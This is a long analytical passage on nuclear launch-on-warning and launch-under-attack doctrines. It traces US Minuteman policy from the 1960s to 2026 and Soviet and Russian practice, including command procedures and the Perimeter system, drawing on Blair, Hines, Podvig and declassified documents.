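A leader who insists that two kinds of sensor detect an attack can't act until the slower one does. If the satellites detect a launch after one minute and the radars after 15, a radar that detects the missiles five minutes earlier gives the leader five more minutes, while a satellite that works 30 seconds faster adds no time.

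Radars closer to the attacker detect missiles earlier, because the curve of the Earth hides distant missiles from them. The United States put its early-warning radars in Alaska, Greenland and England, where they could detect Soviet ICBMs in mid-flight. A radar in North Dakota could track the missiles only near the end of their flight, when its data would be more precise but too late for most decisions. Two of the three early-warning sites were on allied territory. A country without allies in the right places has to rely on radars at its own borders, as Russia largely does.

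A sensor can also detect missiles early but report them late. Around 1970 the United States used a radar system that bounced signals off the upper atmosphere to see over the horizon. According to McDonnell Douglas, it detected missiles within about 100 seconds of launch, but computers needed up to five more minutes to verify the detection. Faster processing may therefore give a leader as much extra time as a new radar would.

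Radars on the American coasts could confirm a satellite warning of submarine-launched missiles within minutes, because the missiles would start nearby, but much of their flight would already be over by then. In 1980 the satellites and the newest coastal radars sent their data directly to all four command posts, so that each could evaluate an attack without waiting for NORAD.

### How the window can close

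An attacker could prevent an early launch by using submarine missiles to destroy command posts, radars and communications while its ICBMs were still on their way to the silos. Hart and Goldwater therefore measured the usable time from detection to the loss of much of the command system, which could be far less than 30 minutes. The mid-1981 Pentagon study that gave launch under attack little chance of success put the interval at 3.5 minutes after the first submarine missile left the water. It found that no combination of equipment and procedures could complete the assessment, decision and order in that time. Blair expects that stealthy cruise missiles fired by submarines off the American coast would probably go undetected for their whole flight.

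An attacker could also try to blind the sensors. The Office of Technology Assessment considered satellites in very high orbits fairly safe, because an interceptor launched from the Soviet Union would take around 18 hours to reach them and the United States would notice. It was more worried about spacecraft that an enemy had parked near the satellites in peacetime and could explode at any moment. Large radars were easier targets, for jamming and sabotage as well as for missiles. The office proposed backup sensors on aircraft and rockets, and argued that destroying the whole system would be so slow and provocative that it would warn of an attack. That argument is weaker if the two sides are already fighting a conventional war, since an enemy might then have other reasons to attack satellites or radars. Losing just the satellites or just the radars would force the leader to choose between acting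 on a single kind of evidence and waiting for the first explosions.

A decapitation strike can prevent launch on warning even when every missile and sensor still works. In one of the Office of Technology Assessment's scenarios, satellites and coastal radars show at the fifth minute that missiles are heading for Washington, and the city is hit at the tenth. Backup command posts aboard aircraft have full information about the attack, but nobody aboard has authority to fire, so the Soviet ICBMs reach the silos before the missiles inside have been launched. In a second version, the president uses the five minutes before impact to authorise the aircrew to launch if Washington is destroyed, and the crew launches the missiles after the city is hit.

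The study discussed several ways around this problem. The president could choose responses in advance and leave an aircrew to execute them unless someone with authority intervened. These instructions might be encrypted so that the crew didn't know what they were. Alternatively, the crew could have the authority to decide. A third option was to accept that early launch would fail in this case and rely on submarines and bombers, on the theory that an enemy willing to destroy Washington must already intend total war. The 1978 Pentagon study called for a quick way to pass authority to a surviving official who understood the warning system. That would require several people to stay prepared for a decision that most presidents have had little time to practise.

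Pin-down also works against missiles that have just left their silos, because explosions high above the silo fields could damage them as they climb. An attacker would use submarine-launched missiles to keep the defender's ICBMs in their silos until its own ICBMs arrived. In 1968 planners at the Strategic Air Command concluded that firing on warning was the best military answer but "politically unacceptable". The launch would also have to be very fast, since the missiles would need to be clear before the first explosion. Builder and colleagues reported doubts that anyone could carry out a pin-down attack, which would demand difficult timing and commit many submarines to a very uncertain operation. They thought better sensors and tougher missiles could reduce the danger further.

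### What a leader cannot take back

American planners accepted the risks of launching on warning much more readily for bombers than for missiles. Under Positive Control, which Eisenhower approved in 1958, nuclear-armed bombers could take off on a warning and fly to waiting points near the Arctic Circle. They would return to base unless they received a further order to go on to their targets. McDonnell Douglas noted that bombers did not need the president's approval to take off, because commanders could recall them. Reagan's 1981 directive still required the United States to be ready to launch bombers on warning.

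Missiles cannot be recalled after launch, which was one reason government planners had doubts in 1960 about firing them on a warning alone. The Office of Technology Assessment mentioned a suggestion that a future system might let leaders disarm missiles in flight, giving them longer to overrule a launch that someone else had ordered. NTI, an organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, writes that a president today cannot countermand a launch order after a false alarm.

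In Blair's schedule, all the American ICBMs have launched by minute 27, and their warheads strike Russia between minutes 50 and 60. If nothing had exploded in the United States by minute 30, the president would know that the warning had probably been false. The bombers would still be hours from firing and could turn back. The president would have 20 to 30 minutes to warn Moscow that the missiles were coming.

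## The United States and its vulnerable Minuteman silos

The United States has kept missile submarines hidden at sea since the early 1960s, and they could devastate an attacker even if no American ICBM survived. Its war plan nevertheless came to include an early launch of its ICBMs. Robert McNamara, defense secretary under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, reportedly opposed the idea. General Bernard Schriever, who ran the Air Force's weapons development, sought approval for MIDAS, a satellite system for detecting missile launches, arguing that it would make launch on warning possible. According to a witness's later recollection, which the National Security Archive cites, McNamara was "furious" and replied that the United States would never launch on warning while he was secretary and Kennedy was president, even if it needed 10,000 Minuteman missiles to be sure that enough survived.

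The story depends on one person's memory, and in 1961 McNamara had assured a senator that 15 minutes' warning was enough time to launch missiles. His later decision on MIDAS fits the story better. He turned the system down in August 1962, partly because of its cost and its overlap with other sensors, and partly because hardened silos had made early warning less important. That last reason is consistent with expecting the missiles to ride out an attack.

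Military planners would have preferred to pre-empt an attack rather than ride it out, but as Burr points out, pre-emption depended on strategic warning that would probably not be available. Presidents were also losing interest in pre-emption. At a briefing in September 1963, Kennedy heard that a nuclear war could cause 30 million American casualties even if the United States struck first, and said that pre-emption was "not possible for us". If the United States did not pre-empt, the earliest it could fire was on tactical warning.

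The Strategic Air Command's 1968 history called firing on warning the best military answer to pin-down by Soviet submarine missiles, a tactic that would not have required accurate warheads. The command's planners knew this policy was politically unacceptable, but they expected the objections to weaken as warning systems improved and presidents could give orders faster. They also listed what the Air Force would have to change, including its safety rules and the crews' checklists.

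A year later, President Nixon's administration wanted a missile defence to protect the silos, and critics such as Senator Albert Gore Sr. replied that the missiles could simply be fired on warning. The White House wanted to discredit this idea as "dangerous and irresponsible". Lawrence Lynn, an analyst on the National Security Council staff, gave national security adviser Henry Kissinger evidence for journalists, including that half of the initial reports from the over-the-horizon radar were false. But Lynn also expected the new warning satellite to produce perhaps one false alarm a year, which made the idea look more workable. In May 1970 American arms negotiators told their Soviet counterparts that Defense Secretary Melvin Laird had said he hoped no administration would ever adopt such a strategy.

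### The fear for Minuteman

By then officials were worried about the SS-9, a large Soviet ICBM. If the Soviet Union fitted it with several accurate warheads that could each hit a different target, a fairly small number of missiles could threaten the whole Minuteman force. A committee Kissinger chaired discussed the problem in about 1971. Its members agreed that the Soviet Union could eventually destroy the silos but disagreed about when. The Defense Department, assuming the worst case, expected the threat by the mid-1970s. The intelligence agencies did not expect it until later in the decade at the earliest.

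Some people argued that the silos' vulnerability hardly mattered, since submarines could still destroy Soviet cities. The committee also worried about politics, particularly how American leaders would behave in a crisis if they believed they might lose a large part of their force. Paul Nitze, the arms negotiator, conceded that the country could be forced into launch on warning, but he saw two alternatives. The United States could build its own first-strike capability, or it could give up land-based missiles and "move entirely to sea".

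Moving the force to sea would have removed the reason for launching early, but it didn't suit the war plan, which still used Minuteman mainly to destroy time-urgent targets such as bomber bases. Even if submarines guaranteed retaliation against cities, a missile lost in its silo could not hit those targets. A quick launch therefore protected the missiles and also got them to their targets in time, which would have mattered even if the silos had been safe.

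Bruce Blair, who served on a missile crew, told the National Security Archive that he practised launch on warning "a hundred times" between 1972 and 1974, as the first warning satellites came into service. He remembered the whole force and its command system as "geared to this timing". If his memory is right, the United States was rehearsing launch on warning years before it became a formal option, and before its intelligence agencies thought the missiles were in danger. The exact date when planners believed they had a working capability remains secret.

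### Keeping Moscow guessing

Harold Brown, a former Air Force secretary who was on the American arms control delegation, made the case for launch on warning in 1970. He thought that the ability to launch on "unambiguous" warning would make an attack on Minuteman "a relatively risky and unattractive" choice for Soviet leaders, and that the United States could develop this ability fairly easily by the mid-1970s. Brown admitted that it was not a "sure tactic", and he did not necessarily want to make it a doctrine. K. Wayne Smith, a National Security Council official who reviewed the argument, replied that it might encourage either side to act too soon in a crisis.

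Frank Perez, a State Department intelligence official, said that in such a launch the president could fire 200 to 300 Minutemen at valuable military targets away from cities, avoiding mass civilian deaths and further escalation. Soviet leaders seem unlikely to have treated the arrival of 200 nuclear missiles as a limited response. Perez said that he was "not advocating" launch on warning, only pointing out that new sensors would give the president an alternative to riding out the attack.

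In 1975 Builder and his colleagues at RAND likewise distinguished between being able to launch during an attack and depending on doing so. They wanted the United States to develop the ability "so that no adversary would dare assume" that it could not launch. They advised against announcing the policy because they expected fierce opposition to it. They also did not think saving the ICBMs was important enough to justify committing to fire them.

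Kissinger, by then secretary of state, brought up launch on warning at a National Security Council meeting in December 1975. He argued that Soviet leaders could hardly count on a successful attack on the silos. Submarines and bombers could retaliate, and if the Minutemen were launched on warning, they alone could cause 80 million Soviet casualties. Fred Iklé, director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, objected that launch on warning was dangerous and "accident prone". Kissinger answered that command arrangements could prevent any launch without presidential authority. Those arrangements would stop an officer from firing on his own, but not a president from ordering a launch because of a false warning. Most of the senior officials preferred to leave Moscow uncertain, and Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, thought it "not to our disadvantage if we appear irrational".

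A deliberately uncertain threat still has to be believable. The Air Force proposed to fire a test Minuteman from California in response to a signal from a warning satellite, which would have shown that the United States could launch on warning. But any demonstration public enough to impress Soviet planners would also have alarmed American critics, and a Pentagon official who supported the test warned that it might revive "emotional responses in Congress". The deputy defense secretary cancelled it.

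In an article published at the end of the decade, the physicist Richard Garwin argued for launch under attack as a remedy for Minuteman's vulnerability. He saw the option as a way to strengthen deterrence, as he did in his later interview.

### Into the war plan

Brown became President Carter's defense secretary in 1977, and his department began to study the option, which it called "launch under attack" in the official sense of the term. The 1978 Pentagon study that objected to rushing presidents agreed with Brown that a credible capability might deter Moscow by creating "great uncertainty" there. But it concluded that early launch was "not a viable alternative for modernizing the ICBM force". Another Pentagon paper called the idea "dangerous, wrong, and ineffective", although censors have removed most of its reasoning.

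A review of nuclear targeting led by Leon Sloss found that nobody had chosen the ICBMs' targets as a set to achieve a particular objective, and that the planned attacks would kill so many people that the Soviet Union would probably retaliate against American cities. Sloss also disliked forcing a president to "use or lose" the missiles when other options were available. The review nevertheless recommended a special launch-under-attack option that would use only ICBMs and hit a broad range of nuclear, conventional and command targets while trying to limit civilian deaths. The National Security Archive doubts that this would have saved many lives, because so many Soviet military targets were near cities.

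Brown accepted the recommendation with conditions. Launch under attack was to be "an interim measure designed to strengthen deterrence" and could not replace efforts to make the missiles less vulnerable. He told his officials to have the new option ready in 1981 or 1982, and to keep it out of the war plan until it fitted properly with the other attacks. But the plan that took effect on 1 October 1979 already contained a version of the option that used only Minuteman missiles.

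William Odom, an Army officer on the White House national security staff, thought this version was a mistake. In a memorandum that autumn, he argued that American sensors were "just not good enough" to establish that the silos were the target of an attack. He also found that planners had put little thought into the targets. Instead of the broad set that Sloss had recommended, they were mostly Soviet silos that would already be empty, along with some conventional forces. Hitting them could still provoke a major Soviet response. Odom's third objection was fratricide. If the president used the option and ordered a larger attack a few minutes later, the first American explosions would destroy many of the warheads that followed.

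Odom wanted Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, to ask Brown to withdraw the option. The memorandum probably went no further than Brzezinski's desk.

### What became of the objections

A few weeks later, when a report of a massive attack appeared on American screens, satellites and other sensors helped show that it was false. This partly answered Odom's complaint about warning. But he had doubted whether officials could tell that the silos were the target, which was harder to determine. Perez had counted on new ground radars to supply this information with "absolute certainty", but the National Security Archive considers him too optimistic about how quickly the radars could do so.

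During the 1980s, planners expanded launch under attack to include bombers and submarine missiles, after the Strategic Air Command persuaded Brown that ICBMs alone could not achieve the war plan's objectives. As a single large attack, it may have been less prone to fratricide than Odom's example, since planners could space out the arrivals in advance. No declassified document gives this as the reason for the expansion, or shows whether planners removed the empty silos from the target list. Sloss had recommended a specialised option to reduce the risk of escalation. The expansion worked against that aim, because the president now had a much larger attack to consider in the same few minutes.

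Nitze and Iklé objected to the danger of launch on warning in a crisis, which better equipment could not remove. Iklé repeated his warning in a June 1980 *Washington Post* article, "The Growing Risk of War by Accident", and then joined the Reagan administration. In 1981 Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 13 (NSDD-13), which ruled out relying on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner". The directive aimed to make the outcome of any war look so uncertain and dangerous that Soviet leaders would have no incentive to start one.

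According to the National Security Archive, NSDD-13 appeared to rule out launching ICBMs on warning but kept the launch-under-attack option. The distinction is very fine, because the Joint Chiefs' definition of launch under attack also allowed firing before the first impact. In practice, the directive let a president decline to fire while Soviet planners could still fear that he would fire. Iklé worried that a president might fire on a false alarm, and the directive did nothing to prevent that.

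The administration denied that it relied on a quick launch, but it tried to make one more practical. The 1981 finding that the command system would probably fail before it could carry out the launch order became an important motive for improving the system. Blair also found that planners gave less weight in the 1980s to confirmed nuclear explosions as evidence of an attack.

Blair became the most persistent critic of this arrangement. He argued that the United States, like Russia, had come to depend on a hair-trigger posture in practice, whatever its directives. His evidence was mainly about how crews trained and how quickly the system worked. It does not prove what a president would have chosen, but it bears on how free that choice would be, because a president with minutes to decide will probably follow the plan that everyone has rehearsed. The Pentagon classified one study Blair wrote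 on the subject for the Office of Technology Assessment so highly that the National Security Archive has never been able to locate it.

### The option after the Cold War

The end of the Cold War did not change Minuteman's alert status. As a presidential candidate in May 2000, George W. Bush called the ability to launch within minutes of warning an "unnecessary vestige of cold-war confrontation" and said that it might create unacceptable risks. As president, he kept the missiles on alert. Burr noted in 2001 that Bush could not order them off alert on his own, because Congress's defense legislation had barred the executive branch from doing so since 1996. The National Security Archive suggests that Bush and Barack Obama may also have wanted to avoid a fight with the Pentagon. Bush's 2002 posture review denied that American forces were on hair-trigger alert, and the 2022 review largely repeated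 its wording.

Obama's written policy went further. The White House's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Strategy of the United States* (2013) called the chance of a surprise disarming attack, the threat used to justify launch under attack, "exceedingly remote." It directed the Pentagon to reduce the role of launch under attack in its planning but said that the United States would keep the capability.

There is good evidence that the Minuteman missiles no longer need launch on warning. In War on the Rocks in 2022, Montoya and Kemp simulated Russian attacks on the 400 American silo-based missiles, assuming that every Russian missile would work and that no warhead would interfere with another. About 205 missiles survived an attack with one warhead per silo, and about 102 survived an attack with all of Russia's deployed ballistic missiles. If every warhead in the larger attack had been as effective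 as those in the smaller one, and failures had been independent, only about 40 would have survived. The estimate of 102 therefore depends on the extra warheads doing much less damage. But even if only 40 ICBMs survived, about 1,000 warheads on submarines would remain, along with hundreds on bombers.

Their study also returns to Odom's point about empty silos. They estimated that 300 of the 400 American missiles would be needed to cover Russia's silos and its mobile-missile, bomber and submarine bases. After an all-out Russian attack, most of those targets would no longer matter, and early launch would fire most of the American force at places the Russian weapons had already left. The 102 surviving missiles could cover the other targets, to which the original plan assigned only 100.

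Montoya and Kemp go too far in concluding that early launch therefore adds no deterrence. Brown's argument was about what an attacker fears before striking, and a Russian planner might doubt the simulation. But that doubt would have to be very large to matter, because the planner would also have to deal with the submarines. Three former heads of Strategic Command, George Lee Butler, Eugene Habiger and James Cartwright, have argued for abandoning launch under attack. Supporters of the ICBM force value its speed, and the Heritage Foundation's *America's Strategic Deterrent* calls the force the "most promptly responsive" part of the American arsenal.

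American experience suggests that a state may prepare to launch on warning even if it doubts only one part of its second strike. The United States did so over its Minuteman silos, although its submarines were safe and officials disagreed about when the threat to the silos would arrive. Removing the doubt did not reverse the decision, because by then the option had its own satellites, training and place in the war plan. A president who wanted to end it would have had to take on the Pentagon and perhaps Congress for a benefit that few voters would notice.

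The Department of Defense's *Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy of the United States* (2024), sent to Congress that November, appears to be the latest detailed official text on launch under attack. It states that the country can launch during a nuclear attack but "does not depend on" doing so for a credible response. ICBMs stay on day-to-day alert. The guidance tells planners to keep working to reduce any pressure to launch while under attack, but it does not explain how or repeat Obama's instruction to reduce the role of launch under attack in planning.

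President Trump's second administration has not produced a formal posture review, and Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators in March 2026 that he did not plan one (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *U.S. Won’t Update Nuclear Posture Review*). In August, Colby and the head of Strategic Command previewed a less formal strategy review, then under way, that would recommend more options for limited nuclear war and leave declared policy unchanged (Liang 2026, *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*). New presidential guidance would follow, and by law Congress must receive a summary 60 days before any changes take effect. In late November, two senators were still urging the Pentagon to drop the reported plans (Wilkins 2026, *New Pentagon Strategy Embraces Potential Use of “Tactical” Nuclear Weapons*).

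The new guidance may also affect whether other countries decide to launch early. NBC News reported in August that the review would play down the long-standing requirement for damage limitation. The Arms Control Association argues that this requirement gives Russia and China a reason to fire sooner in a crisis, before American weapons can reach their missiles. American officials once had a similar fear about the threat from the Soviet SS-9 to their Minuteman silos.

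## Soviet and Russian practice

The Soviet Union kept a larger share of its nuclear forces in silos than the United States did, so it had more to lose from an attack on them. Launch on warning would have been an obvious way to avoid that loss, but specialists disagree about whether Soviet leaders adopted it.

Bruce Blair believed that Russia relied on launch on warning more heavily than the United States did. His paper *The Plight of the Russian Military and Nuclear Control*, written in about 1998 for a commission on missile threats, called it Russia's main option. Russian commanders evidently feared that if they absorbed a systematic attack, they could retaliate with only tens of weapons. For an earlier book, *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War*, Blair had talked to Russians who had served in missile and submarine launch crews. John Hines, a former analyst of Soviet strategy for the US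 government, interviewed retired Soviet generals, weapons designers and party officials in the early 1990s. His *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (1995) described "extensive preparations" both for launching on tactical warning and for pure retaliation.

Pavel Podvig, who runs a research project on Russian nuclear forces, disagrees. In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025), he writes that Soviet planners considered launch on warning in the late 1960s and rejected it. They built a command system that let leaders wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before deciding to retaliate. His most important witness is Gennady Khromov, who worked with the Soviet Military-Industrial Commission from the 1960s and took part in many decisions about missiles and arms control.

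Podvig's earlier work was closer to Blair's view. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book that Podvig edited, described the main Soviet option as the "counterstrike or launch-on-warning strike". It also took much of its account of the command system from Blair. Khromov wrote corrections by hand in a copy of the Russian edition.

### Three terms and their translation

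Khromov complained that the book had borrowed American categories. Soviet planners distinguished three kinds of strike by what had already happened before launch.

| Russian term | Literal meaning | When the missiles leave, according to Khromov | English equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Vstrechnyy udar* | Meeting strike | Before any attacking warhead lands | Launch on warning |
| *Otvetno-vstrechnyy udar* | Retaliatory-meeting strike | After the first explosions, while the attack continues | Launch under attack |
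| *Otvetnyy udar* | Retaliatory strike | After the attack | Ride-out |

Sources disagree about the middle term, *otvetno-vstrechnyy udar*. Many writers use it for launch on warning, and "meeting" suggests missiles that cross in flight. Hines, citing a General Staff analyst, described it as a strike in which Soviet missiles would leave when sensors detected an American launch and would pass the American missiles in mid-air. Khromov insisted that the order for the same strike could go out only after the first nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. The English terms add to the confusion, because "launch under attack" has two meanings and Hines uses both it and "launch on warning" for Soviet plans.

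The disputed term, *otvetno-vstrechnyy udar*, also appears in one of the few Soviet documents on the subject, a military note from about 1990 entitled *Справка по ракетным комплексам мобильного базирования* ("A note on mobile missile systems"). Podvig (2021), in *A note on mobile missiles*, translated the term as launch under attack and observed that the note mentions ride-out and launch under attack but not launch on warning. The note can't show whose definition is correct, because it contains no launch on warning if Khromov's definition is right but makes launch on warning the main job of the silo-based missiles if Hines's informants were right. It was also a defence of mobile missiles, so there was little reason to list every option.

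Translation doesn't explain the whole disagreement. Hines summarises lectures given at the General Staff's academy between 1973 and 1975, which envisaged releasing a retaliatory strike before American weapons hit their targets. The warning was to reach the high command within three to four minutes. This is launch on warning, whatever the Russian term, but the lectures don't prove that the Soviet Union could carry it out. Hines dates the capability to the mid-1970s and credits over-the-horizon radars and warning satellites. According to Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, however, the satellites began limited operations only in 1978 and entered full service in 1982.

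### Choosing to ride out an attack

The Soviet Union could not have launched its missiles on warning in the early 1960s. General Andriian Danilevich, who advised the chief of the General Staff on doctrine, told Hines that crews needed five or six hours to fuel them and another two or three to attach the warheads. The first silos were also very weak. In tests with conventional explosives, the shock from a blast a kilometre away could push a silo three metres out of the ground.

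The officers Hines interviewed recalled that the military relied on pre-emption. Podvig describes a less settled strategy, in which commanders assumed that a crisis would give them time to ready their forces and many launchers would survive an attack or fire first.

A quarrel among missile designers, which participants called the "small civil war", then forced the government to choose a strategy. One side wanted large numbers of missiles in cheap silos, useful mainly for striking first. The other wanted missiles that could survive an attack. Defence Minister Andrei Grechko, who remembered the German surprise attack of 1941, reportedly objected to waiting "to be struck on the head". Iurii Mozzhorin, who directed the leading missile research institute, sarcastically suggested building even more launchers out of wood after a deputy minister argued that the money for stronger silos would buy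 72 more.

In July 1969 Mstislav Keldysh, president of the Academy of Sciences, told the Defence Council that the country needed an effective second strike to deter an American attack. The council accepted his argument about strategy but couldn't choose between the two competing missiles, so it ordered both.

According to Podvig, the Soviet strategy was to ride out an attack before retaliating, which Soviet planners called a "deep second strike". American missiles of the 1970s were not accurate enough to disarm the Soviet Union, so planners were fairly confident that many of their own would survive. Geography also made launch on warning harder, since Soviet radars could detect incoming missiles only late in their flight. In Podvig's view, satellites could confirm an attack but did not give leaders more time to decide.

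Officers also doubted that politicians would decide within the few minutes that launch on warning allows. Danilevich witnessed an exercise in 1972 in which Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, heard that a simulated American first strike had killed 80 million Soviet citizens. Officers then asked him to press a button to authorise retaliation. Brezhnev turned pale, his hand shook, and he asked Grechko several times whether this was definitely an exercise. According to Danilevich, the political leadership did not take part in another nuclear exercise up to 1990.

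### More accurate American missiles

As American missiles improved, the Soviet Union could rely less on riding out an attack. Using Soviet archives, Podvig found that in 1979 only 334 of the country's 1,398 silos could withstand a pressure of 1,500 psi, while 580 could withstand no more than 150. About 300 ICBMs could still have survived an American first strike, but that number would shrink as the United States deployed more accurate and powerful warheads. According to Soviet estimates collected by Hines, better accuracy and other improvements had tripled the effective power of the American arsenal by the early 1980s.

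In those years the Soviet Union started to prepare its forces to launch during an attack. A missile had to survive in its silo while warheads struck the neighbouring silos, then fly out through the effects of the explosions. Nuclear tests in the late 1970s had shown that electronics were the weak point, so designers rebuilt the guidance systems with radiation-resistant parts. Khromov recalled that the programme cost as much as the hardened silos of the early 1970s. One result was the R-36M2, a heavy missile first deployed in 1988, with a black coating meant to help it fly through a mushroom cloud.

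This expense is good evidence for Khromov's account. A government that expected to launch its missiles before the first explosion would have had much less reason to pay for missiles that could fly through one. It would still have had some reason, because warheads from submarines might arrive during the launch.

The growing threat also led the Soviet Union to invest in mobile missiles, which are harder to find. The Soviet note attributes their introduction to the accuracy, power and readiness of the American Minuteman IIIA, MX and Trident II. But development of the Topol, a single-warhead missile carried by a large truck, began in 1977, years before the MX and Trident II entered service. Either planners were looking well ahead, or the note's explanation is a later justification for an older project.

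Fear of American accuracy explains the direction of Soviet policy well, but not completely. In 1985, about 40% of Soviet silos still could not withstand more than 150 psi, and a government that feared mainly for its silos is unlikely to have accepted this. Podvig attributes much of the Soviet build-up to the inertia of the arms industry.

Another, older worry was that the launch order might not reach the missiles after an attack. Hardening the silos did not protect the links that carried the order. Aleksei Kalashnikov, a former chairman of the missile forces' scientific committee, calculated that the Soviet Union could launch only 2% of its missiles after a full-scale attack. The missile forces' own research institute put the figure at 10%. Both are well below the roughly 21% of ICBMs that Podvig thinks could have survived in 1979.

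In the early 1980s the United States was preparing to station Pershing II missiles in Western Europe, and Soviet leaders feared they would be used for a decapitation strike. Blair reported that the Soviet Union developed and tested a link that would have let political leaders fire some land-based missiles without going through the General Staff, to save a few minutes. The link was a response to short flight times and the danger to the leadership, and it went much further towards launch on warning than the hardening programme did.

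### Eighty targets

The pressure to launch early depends partly on how much retaliation a government thinks it needs. Podvig reports a Soviet estimate that only about 15% of mobile launchers would survive an attack, and that these could destroy 80 targets in the United States.

The figure of 80 targets comes from the note of about 1990. The 15% figure does not appear there, but it fits the other numbers. The Soviet Union had 267 mobile missiles with 483 warheads, and 15% of those warheads is about 72. Mobile missiles were to carry out 90% of the missile forces' tasks in a retaliatory strike, and 90% of 80 targets is also 72. Podvig had earlier suggested that the survivors would be the missiles already on patrol, about 50 Topols and one train with three ten-warhead missiles, which together would carry 80 warheads. Both calculations assume that every surviving warhead destroys a target.

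Only about 20% of the mobile regiments were on patrol or in field positions in peacetime, but all of them would leave their bases at the highest readiness. A surprise attack was therefore the worst case, though also the least likely. The planners' goal was 200 targets, but they expected to reach only 150 by 2000. Podvig considers the goal arbitrary and doubts that threatening 200 targets would deter better than threatening 80. A leader who shared that view could have waited before launching, but a planner who took the goal seriously would have wanted to launch the silo missiles too, since they were to account for over 70% of an *otvetno-vstrechnyy* (launch-on-warning) strike.

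The note said American satellites could recognise mobile launchers at intervals of one to four days, and proposed more movement and electronic countermeasures in response. It warned that relying on mobile missiles alone would be risky after 2000. Researchers were already studying silos about 50 times as hard as the best existing ones.

A lack of money weakened the mobile force in the 1990s. According to Blair, Russia typically kept only two of its 26 missile submarines on patrol and could disperse only one or two of its 40 or so regiments of truck-mounted Topol missiles. The other Topols stayed in garages, where they were easier to destroy than missiles in silos. Russia kept some of the missiles in garages and on submarines in port ready to launch on warning. Blair could therefore be right about Russia in the 1990s even if Khromov was right about the Soviet Union in the 1980s.

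### From alarm to launch order

In peacetime, Soviet nuclear forces could not physically carry out a launch order. Podvig describes the steps that would have made a launch possible. An alarm from the warning system indicated whether the threat was a single target, a group or a massive launch. The command centres of the warning forces and air defence would normally assess the alarm before it reached the General Staff, although the most serious alarms may have gone up the chain of command automatically.

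If the General Staff judged the alarm valid, its duty officer would call the leadership into a conference over a secure network called Kavkaz. The conference is thought to have included the head of the Communist Party, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff, and would now include the president. Podvig thinks the Soviet leader almost certainly could not order a launch alone.

The participants could then use their portable terminals, the "nuclear suitcases" known as Cheget, to send a preliminary command. This command opened the channels for a launch order and made a launch physically possible, but did not launch any missiles. Leaders could therefore issue it on evidence that would not justify a nuclear strike. No account of the false alarms of 1983 and 1995 suggests that they issued it then.

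After the preliminary command, the General Staff would wait for confirmation of the attack, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. The leadership would decide whether to give the launch order only after receiving that confirmation. It might have dismissed a single explosion as an accident.

*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* describes another safeguard. The launch codes could go out only after a "missile attack" signal from the warning system, which usually required radars to confirm what the satellites had detected. To strike first, the Soviet leader and the defence minister would have had to order the staff to create this signal by hand, so the leader could not start a nuclear war alone.

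Podvig and Blair disagree about whether Soviet leaders would have waited for nuclear explosions before launching. Podvig accepts that the system technically allowed them to launch on sensor data alone, but thinks they would have found doing so extremely risky. If he is right, the Soviet Union had a launch-on-warning capability but did not rely on it.

Blair's evidence is that the Russian command system was designed to get a decision from the president within ten minutes, and that crews of submarines in port had shown they could fire within 9 to 15 minutes of an order. But launching under attack also requires great speed, since the first warheads might hit Moscow only minutes before others reached the silos. Khromov himself noted that it demanded readier forces and faster command than riding out an attack did. The drills Blair describes would therefore have suited either launch on warning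 or launch under attack.

Telling the two apart requires knowing what evidence Soviet leaders had to have before giving the order. For this, Podvig relies on Khromov and on a book by Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet officer who specialised in command systems. Both are knowledgeable, but neither can show what frightened leaders would have done with a working system and only a few minutes to decide.

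### Perimeter

Waiting for explosions before retaliating left Soviet leaders open to decapitation. To guard against this, the Soviet Union built reserve command posts and a communications system called Perimeter. If ordinary links failed, Perimeter would launch command rockets, which carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. As they flew, the rockets would broadcast the launch order and codes over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes. Missiles in silos could then launch without any action by their crews.

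In Podvig's account, the preliminary command authorised at least one reserve post to give the launch order if it detected nuclear explosions and established that both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post were gone. Perimeter reduced the pressure to launch on warning because a leader who was unsure about an alarm could send the preliminary command and wait, knowing that retaliation would probably follow even if he died.

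It is much less clear how automatic the system was. Some accounts call it the Dead Hand, which RAND describes as an automated system that can launch without real-time commands from the national leadership. Blair called it "quasi-automatic". Vitalii Kataev, a Central Committee adviser on defence industry, told Hines that once leaders had unblocked the system in a crisis, sensors near each command rocket could trigger the rocket with no human involved if they registered light, ground shock, radiation or a change in air pressure. General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the missile forces, also described the automatic trigger as operational.

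Viktor Surikov, who said he had helped design the trigger, told Hines that the military leadership had rejected it on Korobushin's own advice. Danilevich recalled that the Soviet Union had stopped the work because it considered such systems dangerous and unreliable. The dates also conflict. Kataev told Hines that the command rockets were operational by the mid to late 1970s, but a table from Kataev's papers, which Podvig published, lists them only from 1984, and then only six.

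Hines concluded that the command rockets were very probably in service and that the automatic trigger had reached the design stage and possibly the prototype stage. Podvig's evidence supports this conclusion. Soviet documents show that officials in the 1980s discussed switching on an automatic mode in a crisis and telling the enemy about it, much as North Korea has since publicized its own automatic strike. The idea did not win enough support, and the system never operated in that mode. Nobody outside the system knows how much freedom the officers in the reserve post would have had, or whether Russia has changed the arrangement since.

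### Russia's satellites and radars

Blair thought the decay of the warning system in the 1990s made launch on warning more dangerous. Only three of Russia's nine large modern radars were working, and two of the nine satellite positions for watching missile fields were empty. Dvorkin wrote in March 2015 that the last of the satellites had stopped working the year before, which left Russia without the infrared half of dual phenomenology. He did not think this ruled out launch on warning, because the decision depended on the radars, and Russia had been adding new Voronezh radars.

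Russia began launching a replacement satellite system in late 2015. Better satellites can help officers dismiss a false radar alarm, but Podvig doubts that they have changed the basic problem of geography. Blair estimated that, with American, British and French submarines in the North Atlantic, Russia would have less than 15 minutes from detecting incoming missiles to launching its own.

The war in Ukraine has exposed Russia's missile-warning radars to attack, which Cold War planners expected only in a conflict between nuclear powers. According to press reports, Ukrainian drones attacked two radar stations in May 2024, at Armavir in the south-west and near Orsk, close to the Kazakh border. Satellite photographs showed damage at Armavir.

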